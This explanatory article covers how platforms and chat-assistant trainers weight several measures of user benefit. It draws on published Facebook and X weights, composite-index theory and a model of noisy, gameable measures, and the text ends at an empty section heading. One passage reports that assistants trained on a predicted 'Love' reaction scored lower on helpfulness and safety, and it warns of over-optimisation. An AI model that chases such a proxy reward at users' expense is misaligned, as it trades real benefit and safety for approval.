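# Setting weights across several measures of user benefit

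## What a weight means when several measures stand for user benefit

A recommender system picks a few posts, videos or articles from thousands or millions, and a chat assistant writes replies. The companies that run these systems judge the results by several *measures*, which are quantities they record or predict and take as signs of user benefit. Examples are how many people clicked, how long they watched and what they answered in a survey. The measures often favour different items, so the company must decide how much each one counts by giving it a *weight*, a number that multiplies the measure in a combined score.

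*User benefit* means what a person gains from using the system, as that person would judge it on reflection. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) defines the true value of an item similarly and contrasts it with an immediate, automatic preference. Log files don't contain that judgement, because people form it later, if at all, and seldom tell the company. *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's account of a 2020 workshop on recommenders, describes how designers first tried asking people for ratings. GroupLens, a system of the mid-1990s, asked readers to rate each post with a single keystroke, and Netflix began with star ratings. But it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to data on what people did anyway.

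*Engagement* is any action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or a minute of viewing. Engagement data is plentiful but can mislead. A clickbait headline, for example, gets clicks but wastes readers' time. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that compared the feeds of 715 X users with the values each user had stated in a questionnaire. X's ranking algorithm was more likely to amplify posts at odds with those values than posts in line with them. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which Meta asked viewers how well a video matched their interests and compared the answers with its earlier rules for inferring interest. The rules had a precision of 48.3%, so viewers said that more than half of the videos the rules marked as matches did not match their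 interests.

Meta's question is an *item survey*, a question a service asks a user about one item. The answers are closer to a considered judgement than clicks are, but there are few of them, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. These predictions can be weak. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms, one of which reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Another measure is *retention*, which is whether, or how soon, a user comes back to the service. Retention takes weeks or months to observe and reflects a person's whole use of the service, so it is hard to credit to any one item. People also come back out of compulsion, so retention doesn't always indicate benefit.

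No measure here is good enough to use alone. Their faults differ, though, and that is the case for using several.

### The weighted sum and its exchange rates

The usual way to combine measures is a *weighted sum*: multiply each measure by its weight and add the results.

$$\text{score} = w_1 m_1 + w_2 m_2 + \dots + w_k m_k$$

Here $m_1$ to $m_k$ are the measures and $w_1$ to $w_k$ are their weights. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes a sum of this kind as the core of the ranking formula on most platforms. Most of the measures are predictions. Before showing a post, the system estimates how likely the user is to like it, comment on it or share it, then sorts the candidate posts by score. A weight can be negative, such as the weight on the chance that the user will click "See Fewer Posts Like This".

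Suppose a video app ranks two items by three measures. It puts a weight of 1 on the probability of a like, 0.1 on each minute the user will watch, and 1 on the probability that the user would call the item "worth my time" in a survey.

| | Like probability | Minutes watched | Chance of "worth my time" | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item A | 0.10 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.80 |
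| Item B | 0.06 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.06 + 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.86 |

Item B scores higher, although A leads on two of the three measures. With these weights, one extra minute of viewing makes up for a loss of 0.1 (ten percentage points) in the chance that the viewer calls the item "worth my time". A's viewing time is two minutes longer, which adds 0.20, and its lead on likes adds 0.04, but the total of 0.24 is less than the 0.30 by which it trails on the survey. At a weight of 0.13 per minute, the two extra minutes would add 0.26 and the items would tie at 0.92, and at any higher weight A would score higher.

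The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate between their measures. If $m_i$ falls by one unit, $m_j$ must rise by $w_i/w_j$ units to keep the score the same. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, a study of composite indices such as the Human Development Index, call this the rate of substitutability between two variables. Only the ratios matter for a ranking, because doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged.

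A plain weighted sum also applies the same exchange rate everywhere on the scale. In the example, an item that no viewer would call worth their time ranks above one that every viewer would, if the two have equal like probabilities and people watch the first for more than ten minutes longer. A designer might accept trading one minute for ten percentage points near the middle of the range but reject that result, and the sum cannot represent both preferences.

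### Units, spread and overlap

The exchange rate between viewing time and survey answers depends on the unit of time. Suppose an engineer switches the viewing measure from minutes to seconds and leaves the weight at 0.1. Item A now scores 0.10 + 24 + 0.30 = 24.40 and item B scores 0.06 + 12 + 0.60 = 12.66. A wins by a wide margin, and likes and survey answers barely affect the ranking. To keep the old rate, the engineer would have to divide the weight by 60, to about 0.0017 per second. A measure with a small weight can therefore still matter. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X's published code gives a weight of 0.004 to a second of viewing and 0.5 to a like, but viewing can last many seconds.

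The meaning of a unit can also change while the formula stays the same. Thorburn and colleagues give the example of a platform that makes its like button bigger. More people press it, so each like is weaker evidence that the person valued the item, and the old weight is now too high.

A common remedy for mismatched units is *standardisation*: subtract a measure's average and divide by its standard deviation (its typical distance from the average).

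$$z_i = \frac{m_i - \text{mean}(m_i)}{\text{sd}(m_i)}$$

Every measure then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the values are the same whether time is measured in seconds or minutes. Suppose that across all the items the app could show, the standard deviations are 0.05 for like probability, 2 for minutes and 0.15 for the survey prediction. Item A is ahead by 0.8 standard deviations on likes and by 1 on minutes, and behind by 2 on the survey. With equal weights on the standardised measures, B scores 0.2 higher than A.

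Standardising the measures still sets exchange rates between them. Equal standardised weights make two minutes worth the same as 0.15 on the survey, or 0.075 per minute, because of how much the items happened to vary. If the app adds long films and the standard deviation of minutes doubles, a minute becomes worth half as much, even though nobody decided that it should be. Paruolo and colleagues make the same complaint about indices that compilers recompute every year. They add that standardisation may work poorly for very skewed or long-tailed measures. The main alternative, *min-max scaling*, subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so every measure runs from 0 to 1. It keeps the scale fixed as long as the two end points stay fixed, but it leaves the measures with unequal spread.

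Spread matters because a weight describes the trade between two measures, while people usually read it as a statement of importance. In practice a measure influences a ranking only as far as it differs between items. If every candidate had the same like probability, likes would decide nothing at any weight. Paruolo and colleagues gauge influence by the share of the score's variance that would disappear, on average, if one could hold a measure fixed. When the measures are uncorrelated, that share is

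$$S_i = \frac{w_i^2\,\text{sd}(m_i)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2\,\text{sd}(m_j)^2}$$

Under this formula, with the standard deviations above and the app's original weights of 1 for likes, 0.1 for minutes and 1 for the survey, minutes account for 62% of the variance, the survey for 35% and likes for 4%. Likes have much less influence than the survey, although their stated weights are the same.

This especially affects survey measures. A well-calibrated model that predicts answers poorly gives nearly everyone a value close to the average, so its predictions have little spread. If the survey's standard deviation in the example were 0.075 instead of 0.15, its share would fall from 35% to 12% even if the weights stayed the same. Question wording can also reduce the spread. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales,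 and they thought "worth your time" was too low a bar to separate good items from very good ones.

Correlation between measures can also make their influence differ from their stated weights, and standardisation does not correct this. Paruolo and colleagues imagine a dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, standardises all three and weights them equally. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, each has a squared correlation of 0.66 with the total score, compared with 0.23 for publications. A researcher could fairly object that teaching counts for almost three times as much as research despite their equal weights. A feed with separate terms for likes, comments and shares is open to the same objection if the three tend to rise together, because their combined influence can then outweigh that of a single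 survey term.

This problem can't always be fixed by working backwards from the influence one wants to the weights that would produce it. Paruolo and colleagues tried this on published indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables. In most cases, no set of non-negative weights would have produced the importance that the developers had stated.

### The levels at which a measure can be an objective

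Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can pursue a measure, and the ranking formula is only one of them. The claim that a platform "maximises engagement" could refer to any of the four.

| Level | What people use the measure for | Typical measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company goal ("topline") | Setting targets for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking content |
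| Team goal ("holdback") | Judging 6 to 12 months of changes against a holdout group that did not receive them | Difference in views, daily users or quality |
| Launch decision | Deciding whether to release one change, usually after 1 to 2 weeks | Difference in clicks, views or quality |
| Ranking formula ("value function") | Ordering the items for one user | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

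Launch decisions rest on the *A/B test*, an experiment that assigns users at random to two versions of a service and compares their outcomes. A holdout group extends this comparison by keeping some users on the old version for months while everyone else uses the new one.

The weights in a weighted sum are part of the ranking formula, but people have to trade one measure against another at every level. Whoever approves a launch that raises clicks by 1% and lowers a quality score by 0.5% has judged the gain to be worth the loss, whether or not anyone wrote down how much each measure counts.

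The same measure can also serve different purposes at different levels. Meta added predicted survey answers to its ranking formula and judged the change in an A/B test with over 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Retention, which Meta treats as a top-tier measure, also improved. Results at different levels do not always agree. Cunningham and colleagues cite a case in which YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of the holdout group. A two-week launch test judged on watch time could well have led YouTube to reject the change.

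A chat assistant has no stock of items to rank, so its nearest equivalent to the ranking formula is the *training reward*, a score that a program gives to each trial reply while an algorithm adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring replies. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) compares three assistants whose training differed only in how much of the reward came from a prediction that users would give the reply a "Love" reaction: 0%, 10% or 30%. As that weight rose, the Love score went up and the average helpfulness score went down, with the larger drop at 30%. Safety scores fell by similar amounts at 10% and 30%. The developers also ran A/B tests with real users, so here too the reward and the test of the finished model were separate levels. An engineer can change a ranking weight in a configuration file, but undoing the effect of a training weight takes more training because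 it has shaped the model itself. Training also optimises the reward heavily, which raises the risk of over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the benefit it stands for falls.

Rewards have the same problems with scale and overlap. In *Two is better than one* (2026), researchers combined a reward that ran from 0 to 1 with another on a different scale. When they added the two before normalising, one had roughly ten times the other's influence on the model, and accuracy suffered. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and Meribe, 2026) covers rewards that have each been normalised but are correlated, so their sum counts the shared part more than once. If $\Sigma$ is the correlation matrix and $w$ the chosen weights, the weights on the uncorrelated components are $\Sigma^{1/2}w$. For two rewards with a correlation of 0.7, chosen weights of 0.8 and 0.2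 (4 to 1) become about 0.82 and 0.49 (1.7 to 1).

Removing the overlap can make a weight negative. In the same example, the correction gives the lighter reward a weight of about −0.16, so training would work against something the developers wanted more of. Olaleye and colleagues saw this happen in an experiment with two nearly identical rewards.

Even when the measures are on a common scale, a weight in a training reward can fail to set priorities. *GDPO* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with separate rewards for answering correctly and for staying within a length limit, and varied the weight on length from 1.0 down to 0.25. It concluded that changing the weights does not reliably make the model put correctness first when one objective is much harder than the other. A plausible reason is that the model can quickly earn the easy reward at almost any weight.

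The weights come from three main sources. Designers can set them, which Milli and colleagues note usually means that employees rely on A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. A service can instead ask its users or other stakeholders. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), for example, participants set weights on basic human values to re-rank their own feeds. Or analysts can learn the weights from data by regressing a slow outcome, such as six-month retention, on the short-term measures and using the coefficients as weights. The predicted outcome is then called a surrogate index.

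## Weights set by designers

Staff who set weights by hand start with a rough scale, test it on a small share of users and adjust the numbers before applying them to everyone. A Facebook spokeswoman described this as standard practice, according to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on leaked company documents.

A/B tests can compare only a few versions. A formula with ten measures and five possible weights for each has almost ten million versions, and Cunningham and colleagues note that finding the weights that best keep users coming back would take many large, long-running experiments. Staff therefore narrow the choice beforehand with surveys and rules of thumb. One rule that came up often at their workshop was that effort and intent are good signs that a user will keep coming back. Participants thought a long comment was a better sign than a short one, and a repost with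 added text a better sign than a bare repost.

Tests on a group of viewers also miss how publishers would respond to new weights, because publishers have little reason to change what they post until the weights apply to everyone. Cunningham and colleagues mention this limit when discussing long-running tests of chronological feeds, which measured only the effects on viewers.

### Formulas that became public

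Leaked TikTok documents, which Milli and colleagues cite, described the app's ranking score as a sum of four terms:

$$P(\text{like})\,w_{\text{like}} + P(\text{comment})\,w_{\text{comment}} + E[\text{playtime}]\,w_{\text{playtime}} + P(\text{play})\,w_{\text{play}}$$

$P$ is a predicted probability and $E[\text{playtime}]$ is the expected viewing time. As given, the formula has no numbers, so it shows which measures count but not how much each counts relative to the others.

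Twitter published weight values in spring 2023, along with part of its ranking code. In January 2026 the company, by then called X, released the code of a new system, in which PPC Land (2026) found 15 predicted actions but no weight values. heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that readers could tell that a block counted against a post but not how strongly. In August 2026 X made a much larger release that included the parameters for weighing each signal, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

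The 2023 figures below come from *Engagement Weight Calculator* and PostEverywhere, and the 2026 figures from Social Media Today.

| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Copying the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (one weight for all negative feedback) | −43 |
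| Mute | as above | −59 |
| Block | as above | −31 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics interpreted the 2023 file as giving a reply 27 times the weight of a retweet, twice the figure in the table. Twitter had updated the file once before the Knight First Amendment Institute wrote about it, which may explain the difference.

According to Twitter's notes to the 2023 code, the weights are so uneven because staff first chose them to make each predicted action contribute about the same amount to the score on average. Staff later adjusted them to improve the platform's metrics. Reports are far rarer than likes, so they need a much larger weight to have any effect. If a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the August 2026 weights add 0.05 for the like and subtract about 0.02 for the report. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds the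 same reasoning in the 2026 code and uses it to rebut a popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes. The weight multiplies the chance that this viewer will report the post, and the number of reports the post has already received doesn't enter the sum.

Both versions value a reply well above a like, although people often reply because a post has made them angry. Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) similarly attributes the gap between X users' feeds and their stated values to users engaging more with posts they disagree with. In a post quoted by 404 Media, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, called the reply predictor the largest contributor to users seeing ragebait and said the company had responded with a "15x boost" for replies to friends' posts. The boost in the published code is smaller. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight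 of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is an original one, which raises the weight to 20, or four times its normal value.

X has kept changing its weights. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's reading of the December 2026 code, reports that the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. The weight on a like had grown proportionally more, to 0.708, so the penalty had become slightly milder relative to likes. One unit of predicted "not interested" offset 86 units of predicted like in August and 79 in December.

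### Facebook's weights for reactions and comments

Facebook's weights are the best documented, because a whistleblower's 2021 disclosures included notes by the staff who chose them. When the company introduced emoji reactions such as "love", "haha" and "angry", it gave each one five times the weight of a like. The Cato Institute defends the choice by arguing that people pick an emoji less often than the default like, so an emoji is a stronger sign of interest. But an angry reaction can show strong interest in a post the person would rather not have seen.

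In late 2017 Facebook users were liking, commenting and resharing less. The company decided to rank posts by a new points score that it called "meaningful social interactions", and staff had little over a month to choose the points. According to Metz, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also looked at experiments that had given some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. The scale for early 2018 was:

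| Interaction | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group or 0.3 for strangers.

This evidence concerned the people exchanging feedback, and didn't show whether someone reading the feed was glad to have seen the post. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society similarly criticized the note for mentioning no survey about the content itself. The definition of "significant" was also a problem. A comment qualified if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words), so a short insult could earn the same 30 points as a message of congratulation. Even an insult from a stranger would earn 9 points, as much as nine undiscounted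 likes.

Facebook ran three tests before the launch. During 2018, the change improved most of the metrics the company tracked, including daily users, revenue and time spent on the feed. But it hurt daily use on Android phones in India, and by the end of September staff had chosen 11 countries for a mix of the new score and more recommended video.

The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, had blamed the new ranking in an email for the success of a divisive post about white people. The post had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while news videos and articles on self-care struggled to spread. In November 2018 a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and a check of 13 other popular publishers and sites showed that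 the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. An internal note of April 2019 described complaints from European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. Parties have a motive to blame the platform for their own negativity, but these weights would create the pressure they described.

Milli and colleagues recount that research inside Facebook also linked the high weight on anger to more misinformation, toxicity and low-quality content. The company still weighted all the reactions equally in December 2019. It later cut "angry" to 1.5 points, and staff planned to cut it to zero around 1 October 2020 under a proposal dated 31 July. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook's data scientists afterwards found that users got less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were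 as active as before.

The Cato Institute points out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so at equal weights "love" did far more to promote posts across the feed as a whole. But "angry" could still have had a large effect on the minority of posts that attract anger, and the results of the cut suggest that it did. The cut to "angry" may not explain all of those results, because the changes planned for October also excluded deleted and single-character comments and altered the weights on other reactions.

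Facebook went further with political posts, announcing at the end of August 2021 that it would pay less attention to whether someone was likely to comment on or share them (Columbia Journalism Review, 2021). Cunningham and colleagues quote a stronger internal statement, which said that the company had removed all the weight on predicted comments and shares for civic posts. An undated internal Facebook document proposed to stop rewarding predicted onward sharing on all posts, because the program that identified civic posts missed too many in countries the company considered at risk.

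### Arguments for setting weights by hand

The usual argument for simple weights is that they are easy to understand. Milli and colleagues write that simple weights give designers a lever they can interpret, whereas more automated methods learn the link between behaviour and value from data. A designer who thinks replies are spreading arguments can find the reply weight and lower it. Outsiders also benefit when the weights are public. For example, anyone who reads X's code can see that Bier's "15x boost" added 15 rather than multiplying by 15.

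The weights are only part of the formula, so nobody could work out a feed's order from the table of weights alone. Cunningham and colleagues report that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments. After X calculates the sum, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, and reduces the score of each further post by the same author.

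Designers can also use hand-set weights to express a judgement that isn't in any data. A regression can estimate whether angry reactions predict that people will come back, but somebody has to decide whether a feed ought to reward anger about politics. Designers may make that judgement for reasons other than the users' benefit. When Facebook's staff were choosing between 0 and 0.5 for "angry", they asked the communications department which would be "more externally defendable".

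Companies can correct a ranking weight quickly, unlike the reward weights of a chat assistant (such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT update of April 2025), but they don't always do so. Facebook had a memo on negative comments in November 2018 and took almost two more years to set the anger weight to zero.

Milli and colleagues add that people may be better than current automated methods at accounting for how publishers will respond. The Facebook case is weak support for this, because the company's staff learned of the response from publishers and parties after the launch. As an alternative, Milli and colleagues compute weights from the properties of each measure, which they tried on data about links shared on Facebook.

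### When equal weights are good enough

If rough weights do nearly as well as the best ones, the lack of method behind them matters less. The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave the classic evidence for this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes compared several ways of predicting an outcome from the same few measures. One was to standardise the measures and add them up with equal weights. Another was to fit weights by regression on some cases and test them on others. A third used weights of random size, with only the sign (plus or minus) chosen sensibly. The figures are correlations between prediction and outcome:

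| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis in patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of graduate students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the human judges every time and beat the fitted weights in two cases out of three. Fitted weights partly reflect chance patterns in the sample, and the two samples of students were small, with 90 and 111 people. In the third sample, of 861 patients, the fitted weights did clearly better than equal weights. A large platform has far more data than that, so Dawes's result is a weaker argument against fitting weights there, at least for outcomes the platform can record.

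A little algebra shows why equal weights lose so little. Suppose there are $k$ standardised measures, uncorrelated with each other, and measure $i$ has a correlation of $r_i$ with user benefit. The correlations of the equally weighted sum and of the best possible weighted sum with user benefit are

$$R_{\text{equal}} = \frac{\sum_i r_i}{\sqrt{k}}, \qquad R_{\text{best}} = \sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}$$

With two measures whose correlations are 0.4 and 0.2, the best weights are 2 to 1 and reach 0.45. Equal weights reach 0.42.

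The result depends on every measure increasing with the outcome, whatever the other measures are. If the second correlation is −0.2 and the designer still adds that measure with a positive sign, the equally weighted sum's correlation with the outcome drops to 0.14, compared with 0.40 if the measure were left out. Facebook may have made this kind of mistake with its anger weight, and a better choice between 4 and 5 points would not have fixed it.

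Weights also matter more when measures are negatively correlated. For two standardised measures with a correlation of 0.5, a 2-to-1 weighting and an equal weighting produce scores that correlate at 0.98, so the choice hardly changes the ranking. If the measures have a correlation of −0.8, the two scores correlate at only 0.71, so using equal weights is a poor way to avoid the choice. Many of the participants whose views Cunningham and colleagues collected had found negative correlations between engagement and content quality, and some had found stronger ones for political and health posts.

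### Exchange rates in the Human Development Index

The weights in a composite index can be easy to read while the exchange rates between its components stay obscure. The Human Development Index gives equal weight to life expectancy, schooling and income per person. More of each is good, so the index meets Dawes's condition. In 2010 the United Nations switched from averaging the three components to taking the cube root of their product. The economist Martin Ravallion worked out what this implied in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012).

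The exchange rate is the amount of yearly income that would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy. The 2010 index measured life expectancy $L$ from a floor of 20 years and the logarithm of income $y$ from a floor of $163, which gives

$$\text{income equivalent of one year of life} = \frac{y\,\ln(y/163)}{L-20}$$

Zimbabwe then had an income of $176 and a life expectancy of 47, so in the index a year of life was worth about 50 cents of yearly income per person. For Norway, at $58,810 and 81 years, it was worth about $5,700. Ravallion objected that a poor country's score could rise with very modest economic growth even if its health system collapsed, and thought most users of the index wouldn't realise this. Jeni Klugman and colleagues, who had worked on the 2010 index, replied that it measures people's capabilities and that nobody should read its exchange rates as the value of a life.

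A government can answer criticism of an index's weights by saying that it may decide policy on other grounds. A platform can't say this as easily, because its ranking formula applies the weights each time someone opens the app. Ravallion's method suits feeds well. A designer can calculate, for several kinds of post, how many extra minutes of viewing would offset a ten-percentage-point fall in the chance of a good survey answer, and ask whether anyone would defend those trade-offs.

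### Proposals to publish the weights

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy research centre, proposed in *Better Feeds* (2025) that platforms publish the input data and weights their recommenders use. It also asked them to disclose the metrics they use to judge the teams that design these systems. This matters because staff tune the weights to improve those metrics.

After X's January 2026 release, heise noted that outsiders could not check whether the system systematically favoured certain political content. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports similar complaints. The numbers released in August let readers calculate exchange rates and follow them from month to month. Mick lists four changes to the "not interested" weight between August and December, so a single disclosure would soon be out of date.

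The main objection to disclosing the weights is that publishers will use them to game the ranking. Social Media Today's report on the August weights advises brands that getting posts reshared is the best way to reach more people on X. X withholds the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, so that spammers can't work around them. It can also counter gaming without secrecy. According to Mick, the code now has labels for posts that fish for replies, and X says predicted replies to a labelled post don't count, though the public code lacks one switch that would confirm this. The Knight First Amendment Institute says disclosure also helps users, because a high weight on negative feedback shows them that marking posts they don't want is worth their time.

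Publishing only the weights would still mislead many readers, as the claim about 468 likes did. A measure's influence depends on both its weight and how much its prediction varies between posts, so a platform would also need to publish that variation and how likely each action typically is.

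## Weights computed from how faithful, noisy and easy to game each measure is

Milli and colleagues propose setting weights with a formula that needs two numbers for each measure: how well the measure separates items the user values from items the user doesn't, and how large the error is in predicting it. They also work out what happens when publishers game the ranking.

Their model has one user and two producers (people or organisations that make items), each with one item. One item is worth more to the user, and the system should rank it first. The system can't observe value, so it predicts each measure for both items and ranks them by a weighted sum of the predictions. The prediction of measure $j$ for item $i$ has four parts:

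$$y_j(i) = v(i) + b_j(i) + \xi_j(i) + e_j(i)$$

Here $v(i)$ is the item's value. The bias $b_j(i)$ covers reasons for taking the action that are unrelated to value, such as a title that makes people curious. The noise $\xi_j(i)$ is random error in the prediction, and $e_j(i)$ is the producer's effort to get more of that action without making the item better.

*Value-faithfulness* is the expected gap between the better item (item 1) and the worse one (item −1) on a measure, before any gaming:

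$$VF_j = [v(1) + b_j(1)] - [v(-1) + b_j(-1)]$$

If the user has a 50% chance of clicking on the better item and a 20% chance of clicking on the worse one, clicks have a faithfulness of 0.3, the difference between the two. The model assumes that faithfulness is always positive, because a designer can reverse a measure with negative faithfulness, for example by counting "did not click" instead of clicks.

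*Variance*, written $\sigma_j^2$, is how much the prediction would change if engineers trained the predictor on a different sample of data. It tends to be high when the predictor has few examples to learn from. It differs from the spread of a measure across items.

*Strategy-robustness*, written $A_j$, is how costly it is for a producer to inflate measure $j$. Effort $e_j$ costs the producer $\tfrac{1}{2}A_j e_j^2$.

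### The best weights for the user

The user's benefit in this model is the probability that the better item comes first. Leave gaming aside for now. The gap between the two scores has an average of $\sum_j w_j VF_j$ and a variance of $2\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2$, where the 2 is there because both items' predictions contain errors. The model takes the errors to be normally distributed and independent, so

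$$P(\text{better item first}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_j w_j VF_j}{\sqrt{2\sum_j w_j^2\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best weights make the fraction as large as possible. A little more weight on measure $j$ raises the expected gap in proportion to $VF_j$ and the noise in proportion to $w_j\sigma_j^2$. At the optimum the ratio of these two must be the same for every measure, since otherwise the designer could gain by moving weight from one measure to another. That gives

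$$w_j \propto \frac{VF_j}{\sigma_j^2}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w \propto \Sigma^{-1}VF$$

with $\Sigma$ as the matrix that has the variances on its diagonal. Weights learned from past A/B tests follow a formula of similar form.

Suppose likes have a faithfulness of 0.6 and a variance of 0.09, and clicks have a faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.01. Dividing faithfulness by variance gives 6.7 for likes and 30 for clicks, or normalized weights of about 0.18 and 0.82. Clicks get more weight because likes, though twice as faithful, have nine times the variance.

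| Weighting | Likes | Clicks | Better item comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likes only | 1 | 0 | 92.1% |
| In proportion to faithfulness | 0.67 | 0.33 | 95.9% |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 97.8% |
| Clicks only | 0 | 1 | 98.3% |
| In proportion to faithfulness ÷ variance | 0.18 | 0.82 | 99.5% |

Weighting by faithfulness alone does worse here than ignoring likes. For likes to get the same weight as clicks, their variance would have to fall to 0.02. Sampling variance is usually inversely proportional to the number of examples, so this would take about four and a half times as many.

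A platform's most trustworthy data may cover only some of its users. In the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025), an expert group calls the preferences users state through controls and settings the most robust guide to long-term value, but notes that typically only a fraction of users adopt such controls.

The formula also adjusts for units. Switching viewing time from minutes to seconds multiplies its faithfulness by 60 and its variance by 3,600, so the weight correctly falls by a factor of 60.

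The formula is less reliable for a platform with a lot of data. If the variance of clicks in the example fell to 0.0001, clicks would get 99.8% of the weight. That is correct with two items, because any positive gap puts the better one first if the system can predict it precisely enough. In a real feed, the bias differs from item to item. Some poor items have headlines that attract many clicks, and predicting those clicks perfectly doesn't make the items better. Milli and colleagues found a related problem when they simulated rankings of many items. The formula's weights were close to the best ones when all the valued items had the same average predictions, but clearly further off when those averages varied.

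They suggest using the theory to narrow down which weights to test. For example, if one measure is both less faithful and noisier than another, a designer can skip every version that weights it more heavily.

### What gaming changes

Now let the producers respond. Each one chooses how much effort to put into each measure, weighing a better chance of coming first against the cost. A unit of effort on measure $j$ raises that chance by $f w_j$, where $f$ is the probability density of a near-tie, in which a small push would change the order. The next unit of effort costs $A_j e_j$. Setting the two equal gives

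$$e_j = \frac{f\,w_j}{A_j}$$

Everything on the right-hand side is the same for both producers. They face the same weights and costs, and a push that helps one hurts the other by the same amount. They therefore make the same effort, so both scores rise equally and the gap between them doesn't change. The best weights for the user are the same as before, however easy a measure is to game.

Producers still put effort into gaming the measures. If clicks are four times as easy to game as likes, the weights of 0.18 and 0.82 lead each producer to put 18 times as much effort into clicks as into likes. Both producers write clickbait headlines, but their ranking stays the same. The best weights for producers discourage this wasted effort by favouring measures that are hard to game. No simple formula gives these weights. They also depend on noise, because gaming does little to improve a producer's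 ranking when predictions are very noisy and luck decides the order, or when they are very precise and the order is nearly settled in advance.

The result for users depends on both producers having the same costs. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) studies the related problem of scoring people (for credit, say) on features they can distort. The person reading a feature can subtract the distortion if everyone is equally able to distort it, but when ability varies, a high value may come from real quality or from skill at gaming, and nobody can tell which. The most accurate score then gives some features less weight than they would otherwise get, to discourage distortion, and gives others more. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) similarly shows why a decision-maker should commit to relying less on data that people can manipulate.

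In the example, suppose the producer of the worse item is much better at clickbait and cuts the gap on clicks from 0.3 to 0.1. The formula would then give likes a weight of 0.40 and clicks 0.60. These weights are only a first step, because the producer would put less effort into clickbait as the weight on clicks fell.

A field experiment in Kenya provides some evidence that such adjustments work. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, measured how hard people found it to change the behaviour a rule was scoring, and adjusted the rule to account for that difficulty. The adjusted rule did better than one trained without regard to manipulation.

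The model also assumes that gaming doesn't change an item's value. Milli and colleagues say that their result would fail if effort made items better. It would also fail if tricks made items worse, and *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) analyses this second case. In its model, creators choose how much effort to put into quality and into tricks. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort, and users dislike tricks enough to leave if an item has too many. Ranking by engagement can then leave users worse off than recommending at random from the items they would accept, because a random feed gives creators no reason to add tricks.

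Immorlica and colleagues also find that average quality can fall when tricks become harder to use. A creator who uses more tricks must also offer more quality to keep users from leaving, so the two tend to rise together, as they did in posts on Twitter. They infer that publishing a platform's metric, which makes gaming easier, may raise quality. This is a reason to doubt the usual objection to disclosing weights, though creators would also use more tricks.

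### The test on Facebook links

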